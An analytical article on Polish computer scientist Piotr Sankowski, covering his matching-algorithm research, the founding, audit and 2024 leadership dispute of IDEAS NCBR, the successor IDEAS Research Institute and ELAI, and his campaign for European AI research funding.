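# Piotr Sankowski on Polish and European AI research strategy

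## Sankowski's research and the founding of IDEAS NCBR, to mid-2024

Piotr Sankowski is a Polish computer scientist, a professor at the University of Warsaw and the director of the IDEAS Research Institute, a public institute for AI research. From 2021 until a disputed change of president in 2024, he ran IDEAS NCBR, a state company that did AI research and trained doctoral students. The National Centre for Research and Development (NCBR), the Polish government agency that funds applied research, owned the company. Sankowski argues that Poland spends too little on AI research and loses people and companies as a result, and he has since made a similar case for Europe.

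Sankowski's background is in theory. He earned a doctorate in computer science at Warsaw in 2005. In 2009 he earned his habilitation (a degree above the doctorate) and a second doctorate, in solid state physics, at the Polish Academy of Sciences. In a magazine interview that IDEAS NCBR (2024) excerpted, he said that in computer science "we are used to understanding everything", while in physics "we often don't understand much".

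The European Research Council (ERC) awards EU money to individual researchers on scientific merit. According to the ERC's profile *Piotr Sankowski*, he was the first Pole to win four of its grants: a Starting Grant in 2010, a Consolidator Grant in 2017, and Proof of Concept grants in 2015 and 2023. Proof of Concept grants are smaller awards for turning earlier ERC research into something usable. He used the 2015 one to set up MIM Solutions, a University of Warsaw spin-off working on AI. He told Maciej Chojnowski in 2020 that he had submitted the 2015 application four times and the 2017 one three times.

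### Matchings by Gaussian elimination

A result from 2004, the year before Sankowski's first doctorate, is a fair example of the research behind these grants. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. A matching is a set of edges no two of which share a vertex. If the vertices are people and edges join those willing to dance together, a matching pairs people off so that nobody has two partners. A maximum matching makes as many pairs as possible. For a graph with n vertices and m edges, the best methods previously known needed on the order of m√n steps to find one, or n^2.5 for dense graphs. Mucha and Sankowski's *Maximum Matchings via Gaussian Elimination* reduced this to n^ω, where ω is the exponent of the fastest known method for multiplying matrices, then just under 2.38.

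They started from W. T. Tutte's encoding of a graph as a square matrix with one row and one column per vertex. For each edge between vertices i and j, one of the two corresponding cells holds a separate variable x and its mirror image holds −x. All other cells are zero. The determinant of this matrix is non-zero exactly when the graph has a perfect matching. László Lovász later showed that the rank of the matrix is twice the size of a maximum matching, and that replacing the variables with random numbers between 1 and R still gives the right rank with probability at least 1 − n/R, where n is the number of vertices. A computer could therefore quickly find how many pairs were possible, but finding the pairs themselves took longer.

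For any edge, a particular entry of the matrix's inverse is non-zero (with high probability) exactly when the edge belongs to some perfect matching. One can therefore pick such an edge, remove its two vertices and repeat. But the inverse changes each time, and recomputing it every round takes n^(ω+1) steps in total. Mucha and Sankowski saw that a step of Gaussian elimination, the textbook procedure for solving linear equations, converts the old inverse into the new one. This gives a very simple algorithm that takes n³ steps. To reach n^ω, they postponed the updates and did them in batches, as multiplications of large matrices. This is enough for bipartite graphs, where the vertices fall into two groups and edges run only between the groups. For other graphs, the algorithm needs an extra stage that breaks the graph into smaller pieces and matches each one separately.

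The practical gain is modest. At 10,000 vertices, n^2.38 is about a third of n^2.5, ignoring constant factors, and on sparse graphs the older methods still need fewer steps. The paper mattered because it settled the long-standing question of whether Lovász's fast test could be made to produce the matching itself. Other researchers have also built on the result. *Fast Matrix Rank Algorithms and Applications* (2012) uses it as a component in a method that is even faster when only a small matching is needed.

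### The diagnosis of May 2020

Sankowski thought Poland did well in algorithms research. He had founded IGAFIT, a European group of algorithms researchers, and thought its international side worked "phenomenally well". He did not think the same was true of AI, and explained why in the conversation with Chojnowski, which the website Sztuczna Inteligencja published on 4 May 2020 as *AI in Poland? Specific actions needed*.

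His main piece of evidence was a comparison. By the 2019 Global AI Talent Report, he said, Poland had the same number of AI specialists as the Czech Republic, a country several times smaller. With about 38 million people against fewer than 11 million, that would mean well over three times as many specialists per head on the Czech side. One count from one report is thin support for a claim about a whole research system, and he offered no other figure for Poland's weakness in AI. A later estimate does point the same way, though less dramatically. The Digital Poland Foundation's *State of Polish AI 2021* (2022) put Poland seventh in the EU with 4% of the AI talent pool, when the country has over 8% of the EU's population. (The foundation itself was upbeat, and wrote of tremendous progress over ten years.)

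Among the causes, Sankowski named the government's draft AI policy, which he said had no clear goals or research priorities. He also said Polish academics still held to an ideal of abstract science that need not serve any purpose, which he thought impossible in advanced AI research. He called university spin-offs "a drop in the bucket", partly because founders had to weigh the university's help against the administrative burden of accepting it. Grant money often went into laboratory prototypes, he said, and projects with little chance of success continued because nobody cancelled them.

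He wanted the state to act as "an intelligent contracting party", naming problems whose solutions would be useful in 10 or 20 years. He had been a member of NCBR's Council since 2016 and was already trying this out by helping to prepare INFOSTRATEG, an NCBR programme in which several teams would work on the same AI problem and compete through successive stages. The programme would also release public data sets, which he thought would be a landmark even if every prototype failed. He was less enthusiastic about the government's planned Virtual Research Institute, which had no money set aside for it and which he thought would change little. He believed Poland instead needed a new institution that could compete internationally and "would aim for the sky".

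The competition format depended on good judging, and the record there is mixed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office (NIK) later examined NCBR and reported in *Organizacja oraz funkcjonowanie Narodowego Centrum Badań i Rozwoju, a także powołanych spółek* (2026) that members of the agency's steering committee had carelessly prepared the test data for the first INFOSTRATEG contest. NIK also found that in one case the agency had let a person with professional ties to a consortium member present the assumptions of that consortium's project. These are faults of execution, and they are weak evidence about whether staged competition is a good idea.

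Two other remarks Sankowski made in 2020 bear on his later arguments about Europe. He denied that AI was going through a conceptual revolution, because neural networks dated from the 1960s and the change since then was mostly in scale. He still expected AI to be everywhere within five years, a forecast that has held up well. He also doubted that ethical or explainable AI would give Europe a commercial edge, because Americans were working on it too and financial regulators everywhere required explainable systems for trading.

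### A company inside a funding agency

On 23 December 2020, less than eight months after that interview appeared, NCBR signed the founding deed of a company similar to the institution he had asked for. Polish Science reported in *National Center for Research and Development creating AI company* (2021) that IDEAS stood for "Intelligent Digital Economy AlgorithmS".

Until then, NCBR had been a funder. Between 2014 and 2024 it signed about 9,500 grant agreements worth almost 47 billion złoty, according to NIK. In a press release about the new venture, which Science|Business republished as *NCBR launches initiative to spur social change with the help of AI*, NCBR explained that its own analyses had found Poland falling behind in AI, and that it feared funding research programmes might not be enough to change this. It therefore planned to employ researchers itself, eventually more than 200 in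 one organisation, where scientists and practitioners would meet every day.

IDEAS NCBR was set up as a limited liability company with NCBR as its sole shareholder. Its management board took office on 12 March 2021, with Sankowski as president. The company's *Uchwała nr 6 Nadzwyczajnego Zgromadzenia Wspólników* (2021), the shareholder resolution on the board's pay, also lists the company's purposes: research in AI and the digital economy, the training of scientists, and the commercial use of results through spin-off companies. Another listed purpose, which reflects Sankowski's own career, was to mentor young researchers in choosing topics and planning publications so that they could win ERC grants. The resolution gave the board a single financial goal, to keep the company liquid, and left measurable targets for a later decision.

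IDEAS NCBR organized its research into groups, each led by an established scientist. The first two, announced in October 2021, were Sankowski's own, on intelligent algorithms and data structures, and the cryptographer Stefan Dziembowski's, on digital currencies and smart contracts (programs that carry out agreements automatically on a blockchain) (IDEAS NCBR, 2021). When Sankowski spoke to Alicja Mrugal for *Doing PhD at R&D Centre* in 2022, there were three groups, Tomasz Trzciński had joined, and Sankowski hoped to add robotics and computer graphics. In July 2021, IDEAS NCBR had also created a Scientific Council, which gave opinions on research policy, the hiring of group leaders and their results. Its first members included Aleksander Mądry of MIT, Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford and Tim Roughgarden of Columbia. Sankowski wanted most of the council to come from abroad because he thought Poles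 overrated their own discoveries when only Poles judged them.

IDEAS NCBR could not award doctorates, so it worked with doctoral schools that could. Under its agreement with a school involving the Institute of Fundamental Technological Research, part of the Polish Academy of Sciences, the two sides chose candidates jointly, and the students took courses at the school and did their research at the company. By 2024 there were 11 such agreements. Sankowski did not intend to keep the graduates and expected most of them to leave for industry or start companies, as he said doctoral graduates do in the West.

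To produce commercial results, IDEAS NCBR's research groups were supposed to choose problems that were too risky for ordinary firms but had a real use a few years away. They would then turn the results into spin-offs, which could draw on NCBR's other funding programmes. Researchers would share in the proceeds through copyrights or the new companies. In October 2021 Sankowski said IDEAS NCBR's algorithms would have "a high probability of implementation".

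### Start-ups, grants and the market in 2024

Sankowski returned to Poland's weaknesses in an interview with Bartosz Martyka, *Poland is facing challenges in the area of startups*. The interview must date from 2024, before he lost the presidency, because he speaks as president, describes IDEAS NCBR as three years old and refers to a new government, which had taken office in December 2023. He now put lack of capital first. He said Polish start-ups find significantly less investment than similar ones in the United States or Western Europe, sometimes ten times less, and many go abroad for it. He cited ElevenLabs, a voice-synthesis company whose Polish founders were building it outside Poland.

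He gave no source for the tenfold gap, and the claim about departures is somewhat overstated. In a reply to parliament that the Sejm published in 2026, the development ministry called relocation noticeable but not massive. About 6% of start-ups from Central and Eastern Europe move their headquarters abroad, and most Polish firms that do so keep part of the business at home. The ministry said that firms move for experienced managers as well as money, and because some foreign funds make relocation a condition of investing. The 6% figure shows that there is no exodus, but not whether Poland keeps its best companies. It leaves out firms whose founders set up abroad from the start, and it counts every start-up equally, though losing one ElevenLabs might matter more than losing fifty ordinary firms.

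Martyka then asked about firms that relied on one grant after another, and Sankowski agreed that Poland had a problem with "perpetual startups", which put winning the next grant ahead of developing a product. He blamed easy access to state funds and the belief that a funded project must not fail. Many projects were side jobs for academics, and few people knew how to turn research into something they could sell. His remedy was to "fail fast" by showing an idea to customers early, dropping it if they didn't want it, and letting the market, rather than councils and agencies, judge projects.

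He offered no data for this either, but NIK's audit provides some. At the end of 2023, NCBR's largest programme of the period, which gave out over 24 billion złoty, had high numbers of completed research projects and supported firms. But on average, only 10% to 40% of the planned number of results had reached the market, and they had earned 1% to 17% of the planned income. NCBR had terminated only 6.7% of its agreements since 2014. Some of the income may still arrive, though NIK thought the programme was unlikely to meet its targets. These findings are roughly what one would expect if Sankowski was right.

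Sankowski also complained about doctoral pay. He said stipends were so far below programmers' salaries, and industry's problems often so interesting, that few computer scientists chose full-time research. Krzysztof Krawiec of Poznań University of Technology made a similar point in another interview with Chojnowski, saying that companies constantly poached university staff and that the finances of doctoral study mattered.

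Sankowski wanted more public money for research and suggested a government agency for AI with a budget comparable to NCBR's. This is slightly at odds with his complaint about easy state funds, but the two positions are consistent if the state pays for training and research and private investors decide which products survive, which seems to be what he had in mind. IDEAS NCBR, however, combined the two roles. It was a state company that planned to own start-ups, and its products were to come from the kind of expert-led selection he distrusted elsewhere.

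In the 2024 interview, Sankowski pointed to a growing number of papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and to the first Polish unit of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning research groups. The company was also helping Poland's railway security guard with AI-based security systems. There were no spin-offs yet, and he asked for patience because the first years had gone into building up the research. NIK agreed that NCBR had been right to create the company and counted about 130 scientific papers by the end of 2024, but found that the company had brought nothing to market and had barely planned to. Under the 2023 version of its plan, the company was to receive 428 million złoty of public investment (roughly €100 million), produce three practical applications of any kind, and earn commercial income equal to 0.7% of that investment, or about 3 million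 złoty.

NIK directed this criticism mainly at NCBR because, as the owner, it had set such low targets. It also blamed NCBR for frequently replacing members of its companies' governing bodies, and a ministerial restriction that kept the companies from starting anything new that cost money for several months from February 2024.

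## The 2024 dispute over IDEAS NCBR and the institute that followed

According to NIK, Sankowski's term as president ended on 30 June 2024, and a vice-president ran the company for the next three months. NCBR's director gave the end date as 28 June. TVP World, the English-language channel of Polish state television, reported that Sankowski "was replaced without explanation in June 2024", but nobody replaced him that month. He continued to lead his research group and applied for another term. The decision that caused the dispute came in late September.

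### Two candidates and no scores

NCBR appointed the company's president directly until 28 May 2024, when the supervisory board took over the decision. However, NCBR appointed the board's members, and the rules required them to agree any change of management with NCBR before voting. The board opened the selection process on 19 July, and only Sankowski and Grzegorz Borowik applied.

Borowik was a professor at NASK, a state research institute for networks and cybersecurity, where he headed the department for AI applications in cybersecurity. He was also vice-dean for computer science at a Warsaw technical university. IDEAS NCBR (2024) introduced him as a scientist and entrepreneur with over a hundred publications and interests including machine learning, cryptography and blockchain.

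On 20 September, five days before the vote, NCBR received emails from people at the company. Six leaders of the company's 11 research groups and teams and five of the eight members of the Scientific Council wrote that they saw no way of continuing to work with the company if the other candidate won. On 23 September the chair of the supervisory board resigned. On 25 September the remaining members chose Borowik, and the next day Sankowski and the company signed an agreement ending his employment. Borowik took over on 1 October.

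NIK's auditors later found that the record of the procedure lacked the assessment of candidates that NCBR's rules required. It contained no points, ranking or reasons, and nobody had minuted or recorded the interviews. The former chair testified that the record should have shown the points, to make the assessment more objective. The chair also said that NCBR's director had known the interview questions and had altered them. The board asked about plans for the company, experience of running a team and making changes in an organisation, but not about whether a candidate could keep the research leaders.

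NCBR saw nothing irregular in this. Its director, Jerzy Małachowski, told the auditors that each board member had awarded points individually and that one candidate had won the required majority. He also pointed out that the warning of 20 September had come as an unsigned Word document with a disordered set of scanned emails. NIK answered that the emails came from the leaders' own addresses, and that if NCBR doubted them, it should have checked before the vote.

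NIK objected to the procedure, and its findings do not show that the board chose the weaker candidate. The choice is hard to explain on research record alone, since Sankowski had four ERC grants, while the only award IDEAS NCBR named for Borowik was a place on a ministry training programme at Berkeley. The board could have had reasons to prefer Borowik if it mainly wanted someone to bring research to market, although Sankowski had founded a spin-off himself. Without scores or written reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the board reasoned this way.

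### The protests and the ministry's answer

Sankowski told Polish media that he believed in the company's mission, that "all team leaders, experienced people, are outraged", and that the situation was "bizarre". Researchers who had won ERC grants appealed to the government. AI researchers and enthusiasts wrote to the prime minister, Donald Tusk, asking for an explanation of the personnel changes. The Warsaw think tank Instytut Sobieskiego backed them in *Zarząd IS popiera petycję*.

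Ciemerych-Litwinienko, Dragan and Drobniak (2024) and 38 others sent another letter to Tusk and the science minister, Dariusz Wieczorek, on 3 October, signing as winners of science prizes and scholarships from the weekly magazine *Polityka*. They devoted most of it to requesting 300 million złoty more in 2025 for the National Science Centre, the agency that funds basic research in Poland. They then asked the government to explain why Sankowski had not got another term and to withdraw the decision, which they called a negative signal to anyone hoping for a scientific career in Poland. Few of the signatories worked in computing, and they included biologists, historians, psychologists and philosophers. The letter is good evidence that the affair had alarmed scientists well beyond AI, but it contains no assessment of the two candidates.

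The science ministry, which had taken back supervision of NCBR in March 2024, defended the selection as a "competitive and transparent qualification procedure". It was competitive, since the board had advertised the post and two qualified people had applied, but NIK's findings contradict the claim that it was transparent.

NCBR was entitled to appoint someone else, and the ministry could have defended that with a better argument than the one about transparency. A state company belongs to the public, and its president's term was over. If the staff can decide an open competition by threatening to leave, it is not really open, and no outsider will bother to apply next time. This concern is serious and probably explains some of the impatience with the protesters. But NCBR knew from the emails what was likely to happen next, and an owner who accepts that risk needs a plan for replacing the people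 who leave. NIK found that NCBR neither tried effectively to keep the leaders nor arranged an orderly handover. Małachowski answered that hiring and firing group leaders was a matter for the company's management.

### The loss of 28 million

A deputy science minister also argued that IDEAS NCBR had lost 28 million złoty (about €6.5 million) in 2023 and had hardly any revenue. NIK puts the loss slightly higher, at 28.98 million złoty, and the company's accounts show where it came from.

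| Year | Operating costs (million złoty) | Loss (million złoty) | Staff at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 25 |
| 2022 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 78 |
| 2023 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 163 |
| 2024 | 35.0 | 34.9 | 135 |

The company's loss each year nearly equalled its running costs. NCBR financed IDEAS NCBR by paying in capital, a total of 85 million złoty by June 2025, and capital from an owner does not count as revenue. A company funded this way that sells almost nothing will report nearly all of its spending as a loss, however well it spends the money. If NCBR had paid the same sums as a research subsidy, most of the loss would have disappeared from the accounts, even with no change in the research.

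In the plan it adopted in July 2023, NCBR also forecast a loss of between 40 million and 81.3 million złoty for every year from 2023 to 2028. The actual loss in 2023 was smaller than any of these. Małachowski, whose agency answered to the same ministry, told the auditors that the company did not aim to make a profit from current activity. The loss figure alone is therefore a very weak argument against Sankowski.

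The criticism that the company gave poor value for money has more substance, and it predates the dispute. In April 2024 an NCBR audit found that the company had made little progress towards stable long-term funding, and that its spending on commercialisation could come to several times the income. NCBR wanted to see plans for earning more.

The original 2020 plan required the company, within five years, to document 25 cases in which its work had affected the Polish economy, issue at least two licences and create at least five start-ups. Annual income from commercialisation and other business was to rise from 100,000 złoty in 2022 to 3.6 million in 2025. The July 2023 update replaced these measures with 26 others, 24 of which could be met in full without any result reaching a user. NIK thought this was wrong in substance and also in law, because the act governing NCBR lets it set up companies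 for research that leads to practical use.

Małachowski replied that the company had concentrated on basic research, which takes 20 to 25 years on average to reach the market, and that its work should be measured by the scientists it trained, its publications, its conferences and its joint projects with business. NIK pointed out that the 2020 plan assigned only a fifth of the groups to basic research and the rest to developing technologies that might matter within three to five years.

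NIK's argument is stronger. The delay is indeed long, but that cannot excuse the company, because its owner had founded and funded it on the promise of a short one. NIK mainly blamed NCBR, but Sankowski must share the blame, since he was president when NCBR adopted the update and took part when NCBR's Council discussed it.

The company produced 12 papers in 2022 and 49 in 2023. By the end of 2024 it had reached 64% of its target for publications and conferences and had raised 7.6 million złoty from outside sources, 87% of the planned amount. It had applied for 161.4 million złoty in outside funding, and funders rejected bids worth 146.1 million. Two large bids, one to an EU programme and one to the Foundation for Polish Science, made up well over half of the rejected sum, so the company's bids failed less often than that sum suggests.

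IDEAS NCBR was a young research centre that had grown very fast and had done little about products. Those were reasonable grounds for asking its president to change course, or for looking for a different one. But the ministry relied on the loss, which measured neither the research nor the lack of products.

### How the company ended

On 3 October 2024, two days after Borowik started and the same day as the *Polityka* winners' letter, the government changed its approach. Wieczorek and the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, announced a new AI research institute headed by Sankowski. "Today, we are working to calm the situation," Gawkowski said, according to TVP World. Although Wieczorek's ministry had just defended a selection run by one of NCBR's companies as transparent, he also promised to reform NCBR, where he said audits had found "no transparent procedures, no clear criteria".

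The protesters had asked the ministers to reverse the decision, but got a second institution instead. Every research leader at IDEAS NCBR resigned between 2 October 2024 and 28 February 2025. The number of people in its research division fell from 120 at the end of 2023 to 93 a year later, and to 54 by the end of March 2025. NCBR had let the Scientific Council's term lapse on 1 July 2024, and all the council's members later resigned. The company's management decided not to renew it and suggested that a council of entrepreneurs might be more useful.

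It is hard to say how far the new institute caused the exodus. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the leaders had announced that they intended to leave before anyone offered Sankowski an institute. But according to Małachowski, their requests to end their contracts only began to arrive around the turn of November and December, when they knew that Sankowski would have somewhere to employ them. The government had made it much harder for Borowik to keep anybody by promising Sankowski a rival institution.

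Borowik had little time to prove himself as president. In November 2024 the company's management met the group leaders, Małachowski and a deputy minister to discuss the situation. In December it adopted a commercialisation strategy under which a research team was to deliver a final product within five years. Borowik told NIK in April 2025 that the company still wanted to do research, and that it was considering replacing the departed leaders with a smaller coordinating team of experts and merging the remaining groups. He lost the post soon afterwards, and from 27 May 2025, eight months after the contested vote, the chair of the supervisory board carried out the president's duties.

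By then the company was preparing to merge with Akces NCBR, another NCBR subsidiary, set up in 2021 to help start-ups grow. Akces had eight employees at the end of March 2025, compared with 90 at IDEAS NCBR, and had earned nothing from outside NCBR. NIK criticised it for many of the same faults as IDEAS NCBR. IDEAS NCBR became part of Akces on 12 December 2025.

The company had cost 83.5 million złoty to run by the end of March 2025. About 6.4 million of that was spent in the first three months of 2025, when the last research leaders were leaving and, in NIK's view, the company could no longer do research effectively. Some of the earlier spending was not wasted, because the papers remained and the researchers kept their training. But after paying to assemble a research team, the Polish state also had the expense of housing part of it elsewhere.

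### The IDEAS Research Institute and ELAI

Wieczorek had wanted the new institute fully operational by 1 January 2025, but the government did not adopt the regulation creating the IDEAS Research Institute until 25 February. According to the October announcement, three ministries were to take part, but the institute answers only to the ministries of digital affairs and defence, and not to the science ministry, which had defended Sankowski's removal.

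Under its new legal form, the institute does not belong to NCBR, so the restrictions on what NCBR's companies may do no longer apply to Sankowski's work, and NCBR's supervisory boards cannot choose his successor. Its main tasks are to carry out research and development with new technologies, including AI, and to spread the results and put them into use. This fits what the old company had become, since the 2023 plan had already acknowledged that IDEAS NCBR was closer to a research institute than to a research and development centre. However, because putting results into use is still one of the institute's tasks, NIK's question about the company could come up again.

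At least part of the old company's research network moved with Sankowski. Tomasz Trzciński, a former group leader at the company, became the institute's director for research and development. He also directs ELLIS Unit Warsaw, which IDEAS NCBR started and which now operates at the institute. The University of Warsaw and Warsaw University of Technology have co-hosted the unit since December 2025.

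The ELLIS connection led to the institute's most visible success so far. At a conference in Brussels in November 2026, the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI) was named winner of a European Commission competition to pilot a "virtual institute", whose researchers work together across borders while staying at their own institutions. The pilot is part of RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), an EU initiative for AI research. Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026), citing the institute's press release, reported that ELAI has 33 partners and 21 supporting institutions in 17 countries, and that the IDEAS Research Institute is the only Polish partner.

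The University of Copenhagen leads ELAI, and the institute's other partners there include Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh, Amsterdam and the Swiss federal institutes in Zurich and Lausanne. ELAI includes eight of Europe's ten best AI research centres, according to a ranking of computer science departments for 2016 to 2026. The laboratory is to work on hard problems in AI, including efficiency, safety and security. Trzciński said that membership would give the institute and the ELLIS unit access to shared European research funding and a network of leading scientists.

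The funding is small for now. The Commission has set aside €17 million over five years. Split equally, that would give each partner about €100,000 a year, roughly enough for one or two researchers. IDEAS NCBR spent more than 60 times that amount in 2023. The award went to the whole consortium and grew out of years of cooperation within ELLIS that began before the institute existed. The institute's position as the only Polish partner is therefore better evidence of the connections Sankowski and his colleagues had built, and kept through the dispute, than of the institute's discoveries so far. ELAI is due to start work on 1 January 2027, once the partners have signed the grant agreement.

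## His case for research money and European AI capacity, 2025 to December 2026

ELAI's €17 million is far smaller than the sums Sankowski has in mind for Poland and Europe. According to figures attributed to him, the Polish state's spending on science fell from 1.27% of GDP in 2005 to 1.02% more recently. The 2005 figure must include more than research and development, most likely the cost of university teaching, because all research and development in Poland that year, including what companies paid for themselves, came to only about 0.6% of GDP. That total has since risen to around 1.5%.

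Poland's GDP is now roughly 4 trillion złoty, so the fall in science funding from 1.27% of GDP in 2005 to 1.02% is worth about 10 billion złoty (€2.3 billion) a year. That is more than 300 times what IDEAS NCBR cost to run in 2023. The science budget has still grown in real terms, because the economy has roughly doubled since 2005, and 1.02% of it now buys well over 50% more than 1.27% did then. The complaint is fair if it means that science funding has grown more slowly than the economy. This matters because universities compete for computer scientists with companies whose pay has kept pace.

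More EU money would not solve the problem. Seven associations of universities and research institutes, including the European University Association (EUA), warned in *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (2026) that European cooperation cannot compensate for insufficient national funding.

### The sovereignty talk of May 2025

Sankowski set out his wider argument in Warsaw on 26 May 2025, in a terse set of slides titled *Using artificial intelligence to rebuild Europe's technological sovereignty* (Sankowski, 2025). Technological sovereignty here means the ability of a country or the EU to build and run key technology without depending on foreign suppliers.

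He called AI a "horizontal technology", one that people use in every field, and argued that investing in AI will therefore speed up progress in all other technologies. This is a good reason to use AI widely but a weaker one to build it at home. Electricity also speeds up every industry, and many rich countries import the turbines they use to generate it.

He then said that AI's technology stack is "very shallow", and that Europe can therefore catch up with the leaders quickly. A stack is the set of layers a product rests on, which for a chatbot run from chips and data centres through the training software and the model to the application. He probably meant that AI requires little accumulated knowledge. The main methods are recent and mostly published, so a good mathematician can reach the front of the field in a few years, while building jet engines takes decades of accumulated know-how.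 This reading fits his 2020 statement that most of the progress in neural networks came from scale.

Scale is also the weakest point of this step. *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the EU had roughly 5% of the world's AI computing capacity between 2022 and mid-2026, and the United States about 72%. Europeans may know how to train a leading model and still lack the machines to do it. The chips these machines need are among the hardest things to make. And if the knowledge really is easy to acquire, others could match any lead Europe gained just as fast.

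In the last part of his argument, on Poland, Sankowski rated Polish education in AI as the best in the world, but Polish research and innovation as "mediocre", compared with "good" for Europe and "very good" for the world. His evidence on education included a second place at the International Olympiad in Informatics and 30 consecutive appearances in the finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. These results cover only a very small group of top students, although many AI researchers come from that group.

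He combined these ratings with a scheme from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2024*, in which countries grow first by investing, then by also bringing in technology from abroad, and finally by innovating themselves. He said Poland had just entered the high-income group and should now take the last step. For this it needed "4th generation" academic institutions, which would support local development by working on global problems. His example was the IDEAS Research Institute, which was to run a nationwide doctoral programme in AI, publish at the main conferences, work on technology with both civilian and military uses, and connect start-ups with investors.

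If Polish students are excellent but Polish research is mediocre, something goes wrong after graduation, and a good place to work would help. Higher doctoral stipends or bigger grants at existing universities could also address this problem, and the slides don't compare the options. The closest thing to a test is IDEAS NCBR, which grew and published quickly but brought no product to market. Its record is decent evidence that a new institution can do research quickly in Poland, but not yet that it can produce the innovations.

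### Fifty-four names and 59 signatures

By autumn 2026 Sankowski was addressing the whole EU, which was negotiating its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026) is an open letter to the 27 heads of state and government and the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission. The Polish daily Rzeczpospolita named Sankowski as its initiator in *„Lista 54”. Czołowi naukowcy i przedsiębiorcy wzywają Brukselę do inwestycji w AI* (2026). But he told Kostanic, who interviewed him for the technology news site The Recursive, that he had been part of the core group that started the initiative and that it had no single leader or spokesperson.

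The name stands for 27 entrepreneurs and 27 scientists, which would be one of each per member state. But in the letter the signatories call themselves a coalition of 59 leaders, and Kostanic counted 30 entrepreneurs and 29 scientists. Rzeczpospolita reported that 54 people had signed, which seems to be a mistake based on the name. The organisers probably planned for 54, ended up with five more and kept the name.

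The sources also differ on the publication date. The54 give 15 October, but IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) gives 18 November, the day Euronews' *Europe cannot 'sleep through the AI revolution'* (2026) appeared. The most likely explanation is that the group settled the text in October and held it back from the press until shortly before the special budget summit of 26 and 27 November.

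The organisers invited each signatory personally and then closed the list. The signatories include the heads of the translation company DeepL, the software company Lovable and ElevenLabs, as well as Octave Klaba, founder of the cloud provider OVHcloud. The scientists include Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics.

### The demand for money

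The most important of the letter's five priorities is a dedicated allocation for AI in the EU's long-term budget, so that AI projects would not have to compete with everything else for the same money. The allocation would be part of the proposed European Competitiveness Fund and the next research framework programme, the EU's main fund for research in all fields. The signatories also want it to attract a multiple of its value in private investment.

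The signatories name no sum and ask only for a scale "visible from Washington and Beijing". The Commission has proposed €175 billion for the whole research programme, or €25 billion a year shared among all disciplines from medicine to history. The signatories say American companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI infrastructure in 2026. Even if the EU spent its entire research programme on AI, it would reach at most about an eighth of that, so most of the money would have to come from private sources.

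In a rival plan from September 2026, a group that included Aghion, the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager and Marta Kwiatkowska, who had sat on IDEAS NCBR's first Scientific Council, set Europe a target of 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*. That would triple Europe's share of a growing total, so if world capacity grew fivefold by 2030, Europe's would have to grow fifteenfold. The target may be out of reach, but anyone can check whether Europe has met it, whereas politicians can describe almost any allocation as visible from Beijing.

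A dedicated allocation for AI would also leave less money for other research unless leaders raise the total. The associations behind the EUA report want at least €200 billion for the research programme and a balance between fields, including the humanities.

The54 overstate the urgency when they write that what is "not secured in this budget will not exist before 2035". The EU announced its AI Gigafactories, the large computing centres that the letter mentions, in the middle of the current budget period, and member states can spend their own money at any time. But a large new EU programme is much easier to start at the beginning of a budget period than halfway through.

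### Rules, capital and customers

The signatories write that Europe must always protect safety and fundamental rights, but that this "cannot mean burying our innovators in bureaucracy". They welcome the first Digital Omnibus, a Commission package to simplify EU digital law, as a start, and want the continuing review of all EU digital rules to lead to binding simplification.

They are more specific about company law, where they want a "28th regime", a set of rules alongside the 27 national ones that would let a company incorporate once and operate in every member state. They also want countries to treat employee stock options alike. Start-ups often pay people partly in options because cash is short, and a firm hiring in several countries now has to follow different rules in each.

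The company-law proposals do not put anyone's safety at risk. The digital rulebook is harder to simplify because some of the rules that burden companies also protect people. Requiring a company to document how it trained a model, for example, creates paperwork but also provides evidence for anyone the model harms. The chapter on simplification does not name any duty that should go, so readers cannot tell how much protection the signatories would give up. Sankowski had doubted as early as 2020 that ethical or explainable AI would give Europe a commercial advantage, and the letter's criticism of "simply regulating the technologies invented by others" is consistent with that.

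The demands on capital also go back to his earlier complaint that Polish start-ups leave the country to find investment. The54 want pension funds and insurers to put part of Europe's savings into funds that finance growing European companies, and they want the EU to complete its single market for capital. They also mention founders who set up in the United States from the start. Pension funds can wait years for a return, which suits growing companies, but many of these companies will fail, and future pensioners would bear some of the losses.

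The signatories want governments to act as "anchor customers", large early buyers whose orders give a young company income and help it attract investors. The same priority covers better access to data, including legal certainty about reusing data that is already public. Until the new budget starts, the signatories want current EU IT budgets directed towards European AI providers.

This last request is in some tension with Sankowski's earlier wish to let customers decide which start-ups survive. A public contract tests a start-up better than a grant does, because the buyer has to use the product. But it tests much less if the buyer must choose a European supplier regardless of quality, and the letter sets no condition on quality or price.

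### Institutes and 35 language models

The priority closest to Sankowski's own work is a set of flagship AI institutes. They should be independent, "governed by scientific excellence", and durably funded by the EU and member states jointly. The model is the ELLIS Institutes, research centres that grew out of the ELLIS network. Independence and durable funding would understandably matter to him after his experience with a single owner at IDEAS NCBR. An institute with two funders is less likely to lose the support of both at once, although each may wait for the other to pay.

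Flagship institutes are also meant to concentrate resources. Kostanic's headline for the 3 December interview was that Europe has 35 national language models and none is competitive. In the interview, Sankowski blamed national silos and duplicated research networks. He has a point, because training a leading model takes one very large run on one very large set of machines, and 35 small runs can't replace it. If 35 countries or consortia split a budget evenly, each gets less than 3%.

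Some national models may be worth having even if they aren't competitive, however. A ministry that wants to summarise Polish documents on its own computers needs a model that is cheap, private and good at Polish, not the best model in the world. The makers of national models don't necessarily see a conflict with The54's initiative either. Sebastian Kondracki, who co-created the Polish model Bielik, supports it, according to Rzeczpospolita.

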